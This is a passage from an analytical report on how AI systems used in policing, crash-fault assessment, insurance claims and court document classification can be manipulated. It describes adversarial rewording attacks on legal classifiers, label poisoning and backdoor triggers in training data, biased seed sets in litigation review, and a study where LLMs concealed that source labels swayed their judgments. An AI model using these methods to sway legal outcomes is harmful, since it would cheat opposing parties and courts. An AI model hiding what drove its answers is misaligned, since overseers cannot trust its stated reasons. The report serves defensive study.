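County prosecutors had already drafted a fuller disclosure for officers. In it, the officer says that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that every fact came from the officer. That may be true of an officer who pastes finished notes into a chatbot, but it would be a poor description of Draft One, which composes the narrative from a recording. The defence could easily challenge an officer who signed the disclosure after using Draft One.

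In a federal case in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis doubted the credibility of immigration agents after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). She also found differences between official accounts and the video. These findings don't prove that the agent used ChatGPT to deceive anyone. An appeals court later set aside her order because the dispute behind it had ended, so the case sets no binding rule on AI-written reports.

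#### What the audit trail records

The AI's first draft would help an investigator find out whether the AI or the officer wrote a false sentence, but in 2025 Axon's Draft One didn't keep it. EFF quoted an Axon product manager who said this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed a statement about reviewing it, but not what the officer had changed.

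Axon defended the design in a statement quoted in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, saying that police have traditionally kept only the final report and not the edits made along the way. That is true of reports an officer writes alone, where every version has the same author, but the version Draft One deletes is the only one that shows what the software wrote.

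Axon's 2026 guide lists a retention report for original AI-generated drafts, which suggests that police forces can now keep them. Some forces also have the software insert obvious errors that officers must remove before submitting a report, or require a minimum amount of editing. These measures catch officers who don't read their drafts, but do little to stop an officer who reads carefully and wants the report to be false.

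A stored first draft would expose an officer who later added an invented threat to the report, because the threat would appear only in the final version. But if the officer typed the threat into the notes before the software wrote the draft, the first draft would already include it. The system doesn't store those notes, so the invention would look like the software's mistake.

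## Crash evidence and the automated assessment of fault

A police report is only one part of the evidence from a road crash. Researchers are building AI systems that use this evidence, especially video, to estimate who was to blame, often as a percentage for each party. Like the crash-severity models described earlier, these systems are still prototypes, and their developers say they are meant to help human investigators, not replace them.

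### TrafficRAG

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Accident Liability Determination*, describe TrafficRAG, which turns video of a crash into a liability report under Chinese traffic law. It works in four steps:

1. Software samples three frames per second from the video, removes visual noise and keeps a limited number of frames.
2. A model that accepts images writes a description of the scene, the people and vehicles involved, what they did and in what order, and any other details that bear on liability.
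3. The system uses this description to search two stores, one with 265 provisions of traffic law and the other with 671 past cases. It then picks pairs of a provision and a case that fit the crash and agree with each other about liability.
4. An LLM writes the report from the description and those pairs, and gives each party a share of the blame.

The search gives each document a score:

score = 0.6 × similarity in meaning + 0.4 × overlap in words

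The wording of the description therefore affects which law the system finds. The system may retrieve different provisions for a driver who "failed to give way" than for two cars that "met at the junction", even if both phrases describe the same video.

Li and colleagues collected 1,584 crashes and held some back for testing. On those, TrafficRAG's split of the blame differed from the reference report by an average of 5.48 percentage points, compared with 7.31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.74 for DeepSeek-V3.2. TrafficRAG's reasons were less reliable, as the law it cited supported its conclusion only 77% of the time.

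Li and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system contributed.

| What the system used | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Description of the crash only | 31.8 |
| Description and traffic law | 23.6 |
| Description and past cases | 15.7 |
| Description, law and cases | 10.4 |
| The same, with matched pairs of law and cases | 5.5 |

Past cases improved the fault percentages more than the law did. This makes sense because a statute may require drivers to look before opening a car door, but it rarely specifies whether a driver whose door hits a cyclist is 70% or 90% to blame. Whoever chooses the past cases therefore has a lot of influence over how fault is divided.

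Every step after the second depends on the description. If the cyclist is wrongly described as swerving, the system will search for cases about swerving cyclists, and the final report may cite them convincingly. Li and colleagues list the spread of video errors to later steps as one of the system's limitations.

The test may also overstate how well the system performs. Annotators revised or excluded some crashes because the facts were unclear or the legal support was weak, and drivers are most likely to argue about those crashes.

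### Shares of blame from dashcam video

*Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tamura and Shin, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, trained to divide responsibility for a crash, in percentages, between the driver of the car with the camera and the other party. It does this directly from dashcam video, without looking up any law. Tamura and Shin trained it on ten frames from each video and written notes about the crash. They compared it with GPT-5, which had no special training for the task.

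| Model | Average error, in points | Within 10 points | Right about who was mostly to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.1 | 79.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained Qwen model | 4.9 | 90.1% | 96.7% |

An LLM produced the "correct" percentages and no expert has checked them, so these errors don't measure distance from a court's decision or an expert's opinion. The trained model matched the percentages exactly in 79% of cases, against 38.5% for GPT-5, which suggests that it partly learned which numbers the labelling model tended to produce. The test was also small. The reported percentages would fit a set of 91 videos, in which case one more mistake would lower a score by more than a percentage point.

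The written notes that came with the video collection may have helped the model a lot, because they described the causes of each crash as well as the scene. When Tamura and Shin gave the trained model only a description of the scene and no frames, its average error rose to 35.1 points. They conclude that the video carries information that text can't replace, but the test seems to have left out the notes on causes too, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the video.

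In a real claim, someone with a stake in the result might write the notes. A driver who sends in a video, for example, will usually explain what it shows.

### Reconstructing the moments before a crash

Many vehicles contain an *event data recorder* (EDR), which stores details such as speed, braking and accelerator position from about the last five to ten seconds before a crash. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined these recordings with written reports and scene diagrams from 277 rear-end crashes in a US government database.

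The system works in two phases. In the first, a model that accepts images combines the report and the diagram into an account of the crash. In the second, a model chosen for its reasoning ability compares that account with the recorder data. It identifies which vehicle struck the other, and which recorder entry for each vehicle belongs to the first collision. Finding the right entry can be difficult because one recorder may hold several that overlap in time.

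Xu and colleagues tested three reasoning models five times each on all 277 crashes, and all 4,155 answers were correct. In a separate test on the 39 hardest crashes, the models made four mistakes in 1,170 attempts. When the researchers removed their written rules for interpreting the recorder, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.5%. Two researchers without formal training in crash reconstruction scored 92.3% on the same 39 crashes, measured against the answers they later agreed on. They took about six and a half minutes per crash, while the AI took less than a minute.

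The system identifies who hit whom, and only in crashes where the vehicle in front was slowing down. This is much easier than determining who was at fault. *AITP* (2026) and *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi Agent Reasoning* (2026) propose systems that come closer to a legal decision because they connect a crash to responsibility and traffic rules.

Xu and colleagues require their model to follow the written records when they conflict with the diagram. That is reasonable when government investigators wrote the records. But if an insurer copied the design and took the text from a driver's claim form, the driver's words would override the diagram, which an attacker could exploit.

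### What a few percentage points are worth

In many American states, a claimant who was mostly to blame for a crash gets nothing. Section 33.001 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, for example, bars a claimant from recovering damages if their share of the responsibility is greater than 50%. Up to that limit, Texas reduces the damages by the claimant's share. A claimant with a loss L and a share of the fault f therefore recovers

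L × (1 − f) if f is 50% or less, and nothing if f is more than 50%

Suppose the loss is $200,000. A claimant who was 55% at fault recovers nothing, but one who was 45% at fault recovers $110,000. When both percentages are below the limit, a ten-point drop adds only $20,000. For example, a drop from 25% to 15% raises the payment from $150,000 to $170,000.

A claimant gains $100,000 when their share of the fault drops from 51% to 50%, but only $2,000 for each further point. The systems described above can't measure fault to within one point. TrafficRAG was off by more than five points on average and GPT-5 by twelve, so an attacker near the limit would only have to shift an estimate by an amount that could pass for an ordinary error.

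The other side has just as much to gain from raising a claimant's estimated share of fault from 45% to 55%. For either side, a small change in the estimate can greatly change the chance of winning, which makes an attack worthwhile.

In a Texas trial, the jury or judge sets the percentages of fault. A software estimate would probably have more influence earlier, when an insurer decides what to offer. An adjuster whose software puts the claimant at 55% fault may offer nothing, and the claimant then has to sue to find out whether a jury would agree.

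### Who controls the evidence

The table lists who could change each kind of evidence and what could reveal the change.

| Evidence | Who controls it | Who could gain by changing it | What could expose the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and witness accounts | The person giving the account | Drivers, passengers, staged-crash rings | Video, recorder data, phone records |
| Police report | The officer, who relies partly on what drivers say | A driver who misleads the officer, or an officer who was in the crash | Body-camera recordings, measurements at the scene |
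| Dashcam video | The camera's owner | The owner and the owner's insurer | The original file, street cameras, the other vehicle's recorder |
| Photographs | The claimant or the repair shop | Anyone who wants a larger payment | An inspection of the vehicle, photographs from older claims |
| Event data recorder | Whoever has the vehicle, and sometimes its maker | A driver who was speeding, or a maker whose vehicle failed | The other vehicle's recorder, skid marks, video |
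| Retrieved rules and past cases | The organisation that runs the AI | An insurer that wants to pay less | Published laws and judgments |

#### Drivers and their accounts

The easiest evidence for a driver to change is their own account of the crash. Michigan's police crash form has a field for the hazardous action that the officer thinks did most to cause the crash. In *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small LLM to fill in this field from other details in the record. It was right 80% of the time, although it almost never recognised careless or reckless driving.

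Chen and colleagues then relabelled one randomly chosen driver in each test crash as distracted and the other as not distracted. The model's typical probability for "general unsafe driving" rose by 46% in relative terms, so a probability of 10% would become 14.6%, which usually wouldn't change the model's answer. The model labelled each crash as a whole, so the test doesn't show blame moving from one driver to the other.

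The researchers were studying risky driving, not attacks, but their result shows that a detail an officer may know only from the drivers can affect the model's assessment. A driver who was looking at a phone has a reason to deny it, though phone records might show that the denial was false.

A missing detail doesn't prove that anyone tampered with a report. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that reports in some US states leave out alcohol in 30% to 50% of the fatal or serious crashes in which it played a part. An AI system that treats a blank field as "no alcohol" would miss alcohol's role in those crashes even if nobody had altered the reports.

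A driver with a dashcam can choose which part of the video to hand over. If he cut in front of another car and then braked, he might send only the last few seconds, which show the other car hitting him from behind. The clip could mislead a person as easily as an AI. The other driver's recorder may help, and an investigator can ask for the original file.

AI can also miss things that a person would see in the full video. If it samples three frames per second, a car moving at 60 km/h travels about 5.6 metres between frames, more than the length of most cars. A brief flash of an indicator could fall between two frames.

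#### The event data recorder

Recorder data can be tampered with, even though it looks more objective than a driver's story. In *Analysis of Data Tampering Possibilities and Attack Techniques for EDR Data*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues showed in experiments that someone with access to the recorder's electronics could manipulate its data. They attacked the evidence itself and didn't feed the altered data to an AI system. This kind of tampering also takes far more skill than lying on a claim form.

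Several people may have access to a vehicle's recorder data after a crash. According to *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), state law decides who owns it in the United States, courts can order its release, and the vehicle's maker can sometimes read it remotely. If the recorder runs out of space, a new event can overwrite an old one, so evidence may be lost by accident.

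Smashing a crash recorder may not destroy its data. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) describes how investigators used an electron microscope to recover crash data from a unit so badly damaged that it could no longer communicate. The data agreed with separate diagnostic records. It also included a record of an older, much milder impact, which an AI system would have to distinguish from the crash under investigation.

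Mayer (2026), in *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations*, points out that vehicle data describes physical events, so investigators can check whether it is physically plausible. Suppose a recorder says that a car was travelling at 40 km/h when the driver braked, but the car left 25 metres of skid marks on a dry road before it stopped. With a typical friction coefficient of 0.7, its speed at the start of the skid was about

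√(2 × 0.7 × 9.8 × 25) = 18.5 metres per second, or 67 km/h

An attacker who changed the speed stored in a car's crash recorder would have to explain why it didn't match the skid marks, and probably why it didn't match the damage or the other car's recorder.

Two records can still conflict without anyone having tampered with them, because clocks drift and parts of a vehicle may keep different times. Older cars also store less data. Mayer notes that the average car in Germany was about ten years old in 2023, so investigators can't assume every vehicle in a crash has the newest equipment.

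#### Staged-crash rings

A ring that stages crashes can control several kinds of evidence at once. Its members may drive one or both cars, sit in them as passengers, act as witnesses and take the photographs. Their accounts will agree because the same people planned them, so checking one against another proves very little.

In one common trick, the ring's driver brakes hard for no reason so that an innocent driver runs into the back of the car. The ring doesn't need to fake the recorder data, because the braking and the collision both happened. A system like the one Xu and colleagues built would correctly identify the innocent driver's car as the one that struck the other.

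A system that assigns blame might even blame the victim. In one of Tamura and Shin's examples, a motorcycle slows abruptly and the car behind hits it. Their trained model put most of the blame on the car for following too closely. That may well be right for an ordinary crash, but the video can't show why the rider slowed down. To expose a fraud ring, an insurer has to look for connections between claims, such as a shared phone number or passenger.

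#### Insurers and makers of automated vehicles

An insurer with a stake in the AI's answer may also run the AI. It could bias the answer without hiding anything in the evidence, by having the system rely on past cases in which claimants received more of the blame. This gives it more direct control than planting false documents in somebody else's database would. The law the system cites could be genuine, and a claimant would have trouble noticing the bias without seeing which cases were missing.

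The maker of an automated vehicle can have a similar advantage. It may hold data on its own servers that nobody else has, and it knows best what the data means. If its software braked too late, the maker could release accurate data on the vehicle's speed and braking but leave out the record of what the software detected. Video and the other vehicle's recorder could show that the automated vehicle braked late, but not why.

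Both of these scenarios are inferences, not known cases.

### Altered evidence in insurance claims

Insurers have already found fraud involving AI-made evidence, though their figures give little information about attacks on AI. LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025* reports that the British insurer Aviva identified more than 18,400 suspect claims that year, and that a growing number, especially in motor insurance, come with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, including invented accident scenes. The total was a record, but it was the first to include the brands of Direct Line, a competitor Aviva had bought. Aviva didn't say how many of the claims involved AI.

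Another British insurer, Admiral, reported that fraud rose by 71% in a year, according to Origo's *Ön is veszélyben lehet! Már biztosítási csalásra is használják a mesterséges intelligenciát* (2026). That figure covers all fraud, with or without AI. Some claimants submitted pictures of the same damaged car with different number plates, and others used AI to make real damage look worse.

The clearest figure comes from the insurer Zurich, which found AI-made evidence in one in five fake claims, according to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*. Zurich UK detected 4,359 fraudulent claims in 12 months, so if the share applies to all of them, about 870 involved such evidence. The detected claims include property and other claims as well as motor ones, and AI-made evidence could be more or less common in the fake claims Zurich missed.

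Most of these fakes seem designed to fool either a person or an AI. Making a dent look larger usually affects only how much an insurer pays, but inventing an accident scene could also affect who is blamed.

A person would see nothing wrong with an adversarial example, a photograph barely altered to mislead image software. *Adversarial AI in Insurance* (2023) argues that such a photograph could make an insurer's software overestimate the damage to a car. The paper bases this on attacks on other image software and does not report an insurance claim in which it happened.

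Software that detects AI-made images may not help much with small edits. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) finds that detectors rely on traces spread across the whole picture rather than on the edited part. Its test set includes about 12,000 street scenes, each in an original and two edited versions. Half the edits in the full set cover less than about 4% of the picture, and a dent or a traffic light can easily be that small.

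Too much suspicion also does harm. O’Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked*, reports that an investigator at a British loss-adjusting firm is worried about people dismissing real footage as AI-generated. An honest driver could then lose a claim despite having a video that proves it. This mistake would save the insurer money, so the insurer has less reason to look for it than for a fake.

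### Attacks on related systems

No one appears to have published an attack on an AI system that assigns fault for crashes. The closest evidence comes from experiments on models that help drive cars, because these models process similar video and numbers.

*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes altered images that cut one driving model's accuracy from 71% to 52%. An older method failed, leaving the model slightly more accurate, at 74%. Researchers have since worked on attacks that carry over to models they can't inspect, as in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026). A claimant would need this kind of attack, because an insurer is unlikely to share its model.

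A claimant would also need the attack to shift blame in their favor. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mostly tests whether an attack makes a model's answers worse in any way. Worse answers are enough to make a car dangerous, but an attack that shifted blame at random would hurt the claimant as often as it helped.

In other ways, a claimant has an easier job than someone attacking a moving car, who may have to put a sticker on a sign and hope that the camera sees it from the right angle. A claimant can spend weeks altering the video file itself. However, the alteration must still work after the insurer's software processes the video, and comparing the video with the original file would reveal it.

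Altered numbers can also mislead a model. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested an LLM that uses a written description of the surrounding traffic to predict where a car will go. When they changed a single value, such as the sideways speed of a nearby vehicle, while keeping it physically plausible, the error in the predicted positions rose by 29%. A version of the model that explained its reasoning was harder to mislead.

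This is relevant to crash reconstruction because Xu and colleagues also turn recorder data into text for an LLM. But their system compares the data with an account of the crash, which might expose a false value. Nobody seems to have tested this.

On false stories, Xu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers added one invented detail to otherwise realistic case descriptions. Several LLMs repeated the detail or added to it in 50% to 82% of their answers. Warnings in the models' instructions made this less frequent but didn't prevent it. The study didn't examine fault in crashes, where a model might have video or recorder data that contradicts the story.

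The with-and-without comparison suggested earlier for STJ Logos would also work for a fault system. Researchers could alter a single video, statement or recorder value from each crash, then count how often the change moved a claimant across the 50% line and how often the system used the rest of the evidence to flag it.

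## Legal text classifiers

A label from a legal text classifier may take effect before anyone with authority has read the document, so it can be harder to contest than an estimate of fault in a crash. For example, an appeal marked as probably inadmissible may go to a clerk whose job is to draft rejections. In a lawsuit, the other side may never receive an email that software marks as irrelevant, and they can't object if they don't know the email exists.

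A small change in score can also change the label. If a court's software scores each application from 0 to 1 and labels everything above 0.5 urgent, an application at 0.49 needs only a slightly higher score to be labelled urgent.

### The same facts in different words

Call the text x and the classifier f, so that f(x) is the label. An attack by rewording looks for a second text, x′, such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), although x′ has the same legal meaning as x

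A litigant usually wants a particular label, such as "urgent". If the classifier has only two labels, any change from the unwanted label gives the litigant the one they want.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same after a paraphrase or a change in the defendant's wealth, and whether it changes when an injury becomes intentional instead of negligent. The second test is needed because a classifier that marked every case as urgent would always pass the first.

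Suppose a simple classifier gives an application points for words that often appeared in past urgent cases, and marks it as urgent when it reaches 2.5 points.

| What the tenant writes | Points | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The radiators stopped working on Monday and my infant is unwell." | radiators 0.4, stopped 0.3, infant 0.6, unwell 0.5 | 1.8 | Routine |
| "The heating broke on Monday and my baby is ill." | heating 0.9, broke 0.6, baby 0.8, ill 0.7 | 3.0 | Urgent |

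Modern classifiers do more than add up words, but they also learn from the words that accompanied each label in the past.

"Same legal meaning" is the hardest part of the definition to test. In conversation, saying that a tenant "left" a flat may mean the same as saying they "abandoned" it, but a tenant can lose legal rights by abandoning a flat. A program that swaps synonyms can't be relied on to avoid changes like this.

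The attack success rate for rewording is usually the share of correctly labelled texts that the classifier mislabels after they are reworded. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 texts correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those, the success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 40%.

### Early tests on court judgments

Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, attacked classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and related models. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the classifiers predicted whether the state had violated anyone's rights, and for cases from India's Supreme Court, they predicted whether the petition succeeded. They only sorted the US Supreme Court cases into 14 subject areas.

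Raj and Devi's program found the words that most affected the classifier's score and replaced them with near-synonyms. It kept a new version of the text only if other software rated it similar enough to the original. They then tried a defence called *adversarial training*, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training material.

The table shows the accuracy of H-BERT, the only one of their models that read whole documents.

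| Court | Normal training | Normal training, under attack | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 81.0% | 39.2% | 83.7% | 69.3% |
| US Supreme Court | 78.0% | 43.2% | 78.1% | 61.5% |
| Supreme Court of India | 74.9% | 37.2% | 71.5% | 58.3% |

The European and Indian cases had only two labels, and under attack the normally trained classifier was less accurate on them than random guessing would have been. If the 1,000 attacked texts were typical, the attack success rate on the European cases was about 52% before adversarial training and 17% after it.

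These figures probably overstate what a litigant could do. The program needed the classifier's score after every small change, and a court has no reason to reveal those scores. It also produced some text that no lawyer would file. In one published example, it changed "failed to tell" to "faulted to tell". The original sentence was already garbled, with "companyld number" where the court had evidently written "could not".

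The figures for adversarial training may also be too optimistic, because Raj and Devi trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of attack. A different kind might fool the classifier more often.

The other models read only the last 512 tokens, or pieces of words, of each document, while the average Indian case ran to 3,208 words. A litigant who knew about this limit could concentrate on the last page or two, since nothing earlier would affect the label.

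#### Brackets and the word "the"

A year earlier, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, had studied why such small changes matter. They found that many predictions by Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal documents, depended on less than 5% of the words. The most influential were mostly punctuation marks and words like "the". In one human-rights case, removing one square bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of five articles.

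A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training data. If brackets happen to be common in cases about unlawful detention, the classifier may treat a bracket as a sign of unlawful detention. Ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake if the test cases come from the same court as the training cases and are punctuated the same way.

The size of the problem is unclear. According to the revised paper, at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's predictions changed on one human-rights task, but the paper's table gives success rates below 0.4% for that task. In another version of the paper, whose figures are consistent, changing one minor word altered 11.12% of Legal-BERT's predictions on human-rights cases and 58.10% on contract clauses.

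Chen, Zhang and colleagues reduced these rates to 7.83% and 17.44% by using software to extract statements of who did what to whom, and giving these to the classifier alongside the original text. The classifier's score on a standard measure of accuracy also rose from 70.0 to 73.4 on one human-rights task. But they chose the cases for the robustness test because Legal-BERT was vulnerable on them, so the rates aren't typical and the comparison favours their method.

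### When an LLM does the rewriting

LLMs can also classify documents, and they are much harder to fool with crude changes. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack, which uses typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases, on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The attack succeeded at most 1.15% of the time.

They then used LLMs to plan the rewriting. One model explained why the classifier had chosen its label, others used the explanation to rewrite the text, and another checked that the meaning was preserved. These steps could repeat up to eight times. Depending on the task, the attack succeeded 47% to 97% of the time against GPT-4o and 61% to 100% against Llama-3-70B. The average cost with GPT-4o was seven US cents per text.

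Most of the successful texts also fooled classifiers that had not been used to write them. This matters because litigants can rarely test a filing on the court's own software.

The tasks were detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, so the rates don't carry over directly to legal documents. Some rewriting also changed the meaning. Sultana and colleagues admit that hateful messages became less aggressive and that the models sometimes added fictional scenarios to fake news. The new label may be correct if an insult has become polite. A claimant whose LLM invents a sick child to make a case urgent is making a false statement, which the other side can disprove.

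Rewording is very hard to detect. When Sultana and colleagues asked an LLM to look for attacks, it caught every ordinary prompt injection without a false alarm. When it looked for texts reworded by the process described above, it missed at least 95% of them and flagged 6% to 31% of harmless texts. Like a false claim, a reworded text contains no instructions for a detector to find. Paraphrasing each text before classifying it, to undo the attacker's wording, corrected the label in only 1% to 25% of cases.

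### Newer tests on legal tasks

Chen, Cai and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a much newer model, to predict which provisions of Chinese criminal law applied to a case. They tried to mislead it with irrelevant expert opinions, emotional language, statutes that didn't apply and planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time, but that rate includes attacks that go well beyond rewording.

The researchers also built LexGuard, a system meant to resist these attacks, which translates statutes into logical conditions. One LLM collects facts for the prosecution and another for the defence, then a conventional program checks whether those facts meet the conditions. Attacks on LexGuard still succeeded 50% of the time. It kept its answer completely unchanged under attack in 26% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-5.2 alone, and was also better at detecting changes that should alter the answer.

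LexGuard takes about 107 seconds and costs eight US cents per case. Running it on every case the STJ received in 2025 would cost about $42,000, which a large court could easily afford. A bigger obstacle is that LexGuard handles only written statutes and can't yet apply precedents or deliberately vague standards, such as whether someone acted reasonably.

Wording can also affect the result when nobody is attacking. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that typos and irrelevant filler changed how accurately LLMs answered legal questions, even though the filler contained no instructions, numbers or legal terms. The same change sometimes helped one OpenAI model and hurt another, so an attacker would struggle to predict its effect on a model they couldn't test. People without lawyers are probably more likely to include typos and filler, so a classifier could accidentally treat them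 differently.

### When adversarial training is worth its cost

Adversarial training can make a classifier worse on ordinary documents. In Raj and Devi's experiments, it lowered accuracy on these documents in six of the 11 reported comparisons and raised it in five. The largest loss was 3.4 percentage points, for H-BERT on the Indian cases, which would mean about 34 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases.

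Whether that is worth it depends on how many filings are attacks. If a is the share of attacks, the two versions of H-BERT are equally accurate when

74.9 × (1 − a) + 37.2 × a = 71.5 × (1 − a) + 58.3 × a

This gives *a* ≈ 14%, so adversarial training would reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than about one filing in seven were an attack. That seems far too high for most courts. On the European cases, there is no such trade-off, because adversarial training made H-BERT more accurate on both ordinary and attacked texts.

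Counting all mistakes equally may be wrong, though, because a successful attack rewards whoever cheated, while ordinary mistakes hurt people more or less at random. If a court considers a mistake caused by an attack ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 1.6%.

### Document review in litigation

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails to search. With *technology-assisted review* (TAR), lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from these examples to label the rest. According to *An Uncommon Task* (2022), lawyers first used TAR in a civil case in 2012, and it has since spread across the US civil courts.

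The lawyers who label the examples usually work for the side that has to hand over the documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) points out that they may have little incentive to search as well as they can.

*Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes a dispute in *Winfield v. City of New York* over how the city had trained its software. The plaintiffs, who alleged racial discrimination in a housing programme, said the city had trained it badly. The court disagreed, but it reviewed the process privately and ordered the city to give more details.

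#### How true labels can mislead

Guha and colleagues explain the danger with a patent case that didn't involve TAR. Qualcomm sued Broadcom and denied taking part in an industry standards group. At trial, Broadcom revealed that Qualcomm had failed to hand over 21 emails from the group's mailing list. The emails showed that Qualcomm had taken part.

If Qualcomm had used TAR and its lawyers had filled the training examples with irrelevant emails from other mailing lists, the software might have learned that mailing-list emails are irrelevant and set aside the 21 that mattered. Every label would have been correct, so an opponent who checked them all would have found nothing wrong.

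The usual measure of quality, *recall*, might not reveal the problem either. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the software finds. If it finds 8,000 of 10,000 relevant documents, recall is 80%. Missing 21 more lowers recall only to 79.8%.

A random check of the rejected documents is also unlikely to find any of so few emails. If the 21 emails are among a million rejected documents and the opponent inspects 5,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. But if they are among 2,000 rejected mailing-list emails and the opponent inspects 500 of those at random, the chance is over 99%. Guha and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy separately for different groups of documents, though the opponent still has to know which group to ask about.

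The choice of examples doesn't always matter this much. In *Empirical Evaluations of Seed Set Selection Strategies for Predictive Coding*, Mahoney, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found that it can significantly affect precision, the share of documents marked relevant that are actually relevant. An opponent worried about missing emails cares more about recall, the share of relevant documents that the review finds. Some TAR systems keep learning from the lawyers' corrections during the review, and Guha and colleagues report conflicting evidence on how much the first examples matter in those systems.

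A company can also influence the software without touching the labels. Guha and colleagues mention including thousands of duplicate files, using outdated OCR software that garbles scanned pages, and stopping the training too early. All of these can happen by accident, and the researchers say it is nearly impossible to tell whether someone did them on purpose. Courts don't always need to establish intent, because American discovery rules let them sanction lawyers who fail to make a reasonable search. Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but preventable with the right checks.

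#### Choosing the question

Researchers are now testing LLMs for this work too, as in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026). A lawyer can describe what counts as relevant instead of labelling hundreds of examples. This reduces the risk of a biased set of examples, but the lawyer now controls the instructions the LLM follows.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models would say a term covers a particular case, using nine versions of the same question. Llama-70B's answers split five to four on 33 of the items. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), rewording the question about human-rights cases changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the answers from five small models. That test used only 30 cases per model, so the lower figure represents about four cases.

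A company could try several reasonable questions and keep the one that finds the fewest damaging emails. Its opponent would probably see nothing wrong with that question unless the company also had to disclose the ones it rejected.

### Poisoned labels and backdoors

Litigants have a legitimate role in training the classifiers used in document review, but not in training a court's own software.

The simplest form of poisoning is to change labels. Someone who marks hundreds of urgent housing cases as routine will teach the classifier to delay tenants' cases. But this affects many cases, so a court may notice that the classifier has become less accurate.

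A backdoor is harder to notice because it affects only documents that contain the trigger. Guha and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned a model that rates text as positive or negative. The model behaved as expected unless a sentence contained a chosen phrase, which forced the rating the researchers wanted. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible triggers, including punctuation, sentence structure and an imitation of Shakespeare's English.

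Most backdoor attacks need access to the training data or to the model itself. The table shows who might have that access.

| Who | What they could change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary litigant | The wording of a few filings | Doesn't choose the labels |
| Company that files thousands of claims | The wording of a noticeable share of the filings | Doesn't choose the labels |
| Clerk or contractor who labels documents | The labels | A second person may check them |
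| Court developer or software supplier | The data, the labels and the model | Contracts, logs and audits |
| Publisher of a free model or dataset | What the court's developers start from | Doesn't know which courts will use it |

Even if a court trains its classifier on old filings, three documents among 500,000 are unlikely to have much effect. But a company that files thousands of claims could affect the classifier without meaning to. If a bank wins nearly all of its 20,000 almost identical claims, the classifier may learn to treat the bank's standard wording as a sign of a strong case. Another claimant could then copy that wording.

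Zhou and colleagues identify free datasets and models as two common routes for an attack, because developers often download them and continue the training with their own data. This extra training may not remove a backdoor. One attack they describe hides the backdoor in a model's deeper layers, because further training mainly changes the top ones.

But to profit from a backdoor, the publisher would need to know that a court had chosen its model, and would need a litigant willing to use the trigger.

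## Legal reasoning and research tools

A legal text classifier returns only a label, but an LLM can also name the law that applies and explain how it fits the facts. A judge can check this reasoning, although it may leave out what influenced the model. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared answers labelled with their supposed source. Their choices shifted towards answers credited to an expert and away from those of unknown origin. The models' explanations never mentioned the source labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

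A party can therefore influence a model without hiding anything. A visible sentence that credits an opinion to an expert may be enough, and a judge who reads the model's reasons might not learn that the sentence made a difference.

### Rule, facts and conclusion

Lawyers often set out their reasoning as a *syllogism*, which applies a rule to facts to reach a conclusion. For example:

- **Rule:** a worker who breaks safety rules and so causes a serious accident commits a crime of negligence.
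- **Facts:** a factory worker broke the safety rules, and a conveyor belt caught fire.
- **Conclusion:** the worker committed that crime, not arson.

In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) disturbed each part in turn. They gave five models 3,323 questions based on Chinese criminal cases. Each question described a case and listed four crimes, the right one and three that lawyers easily confuse with it.

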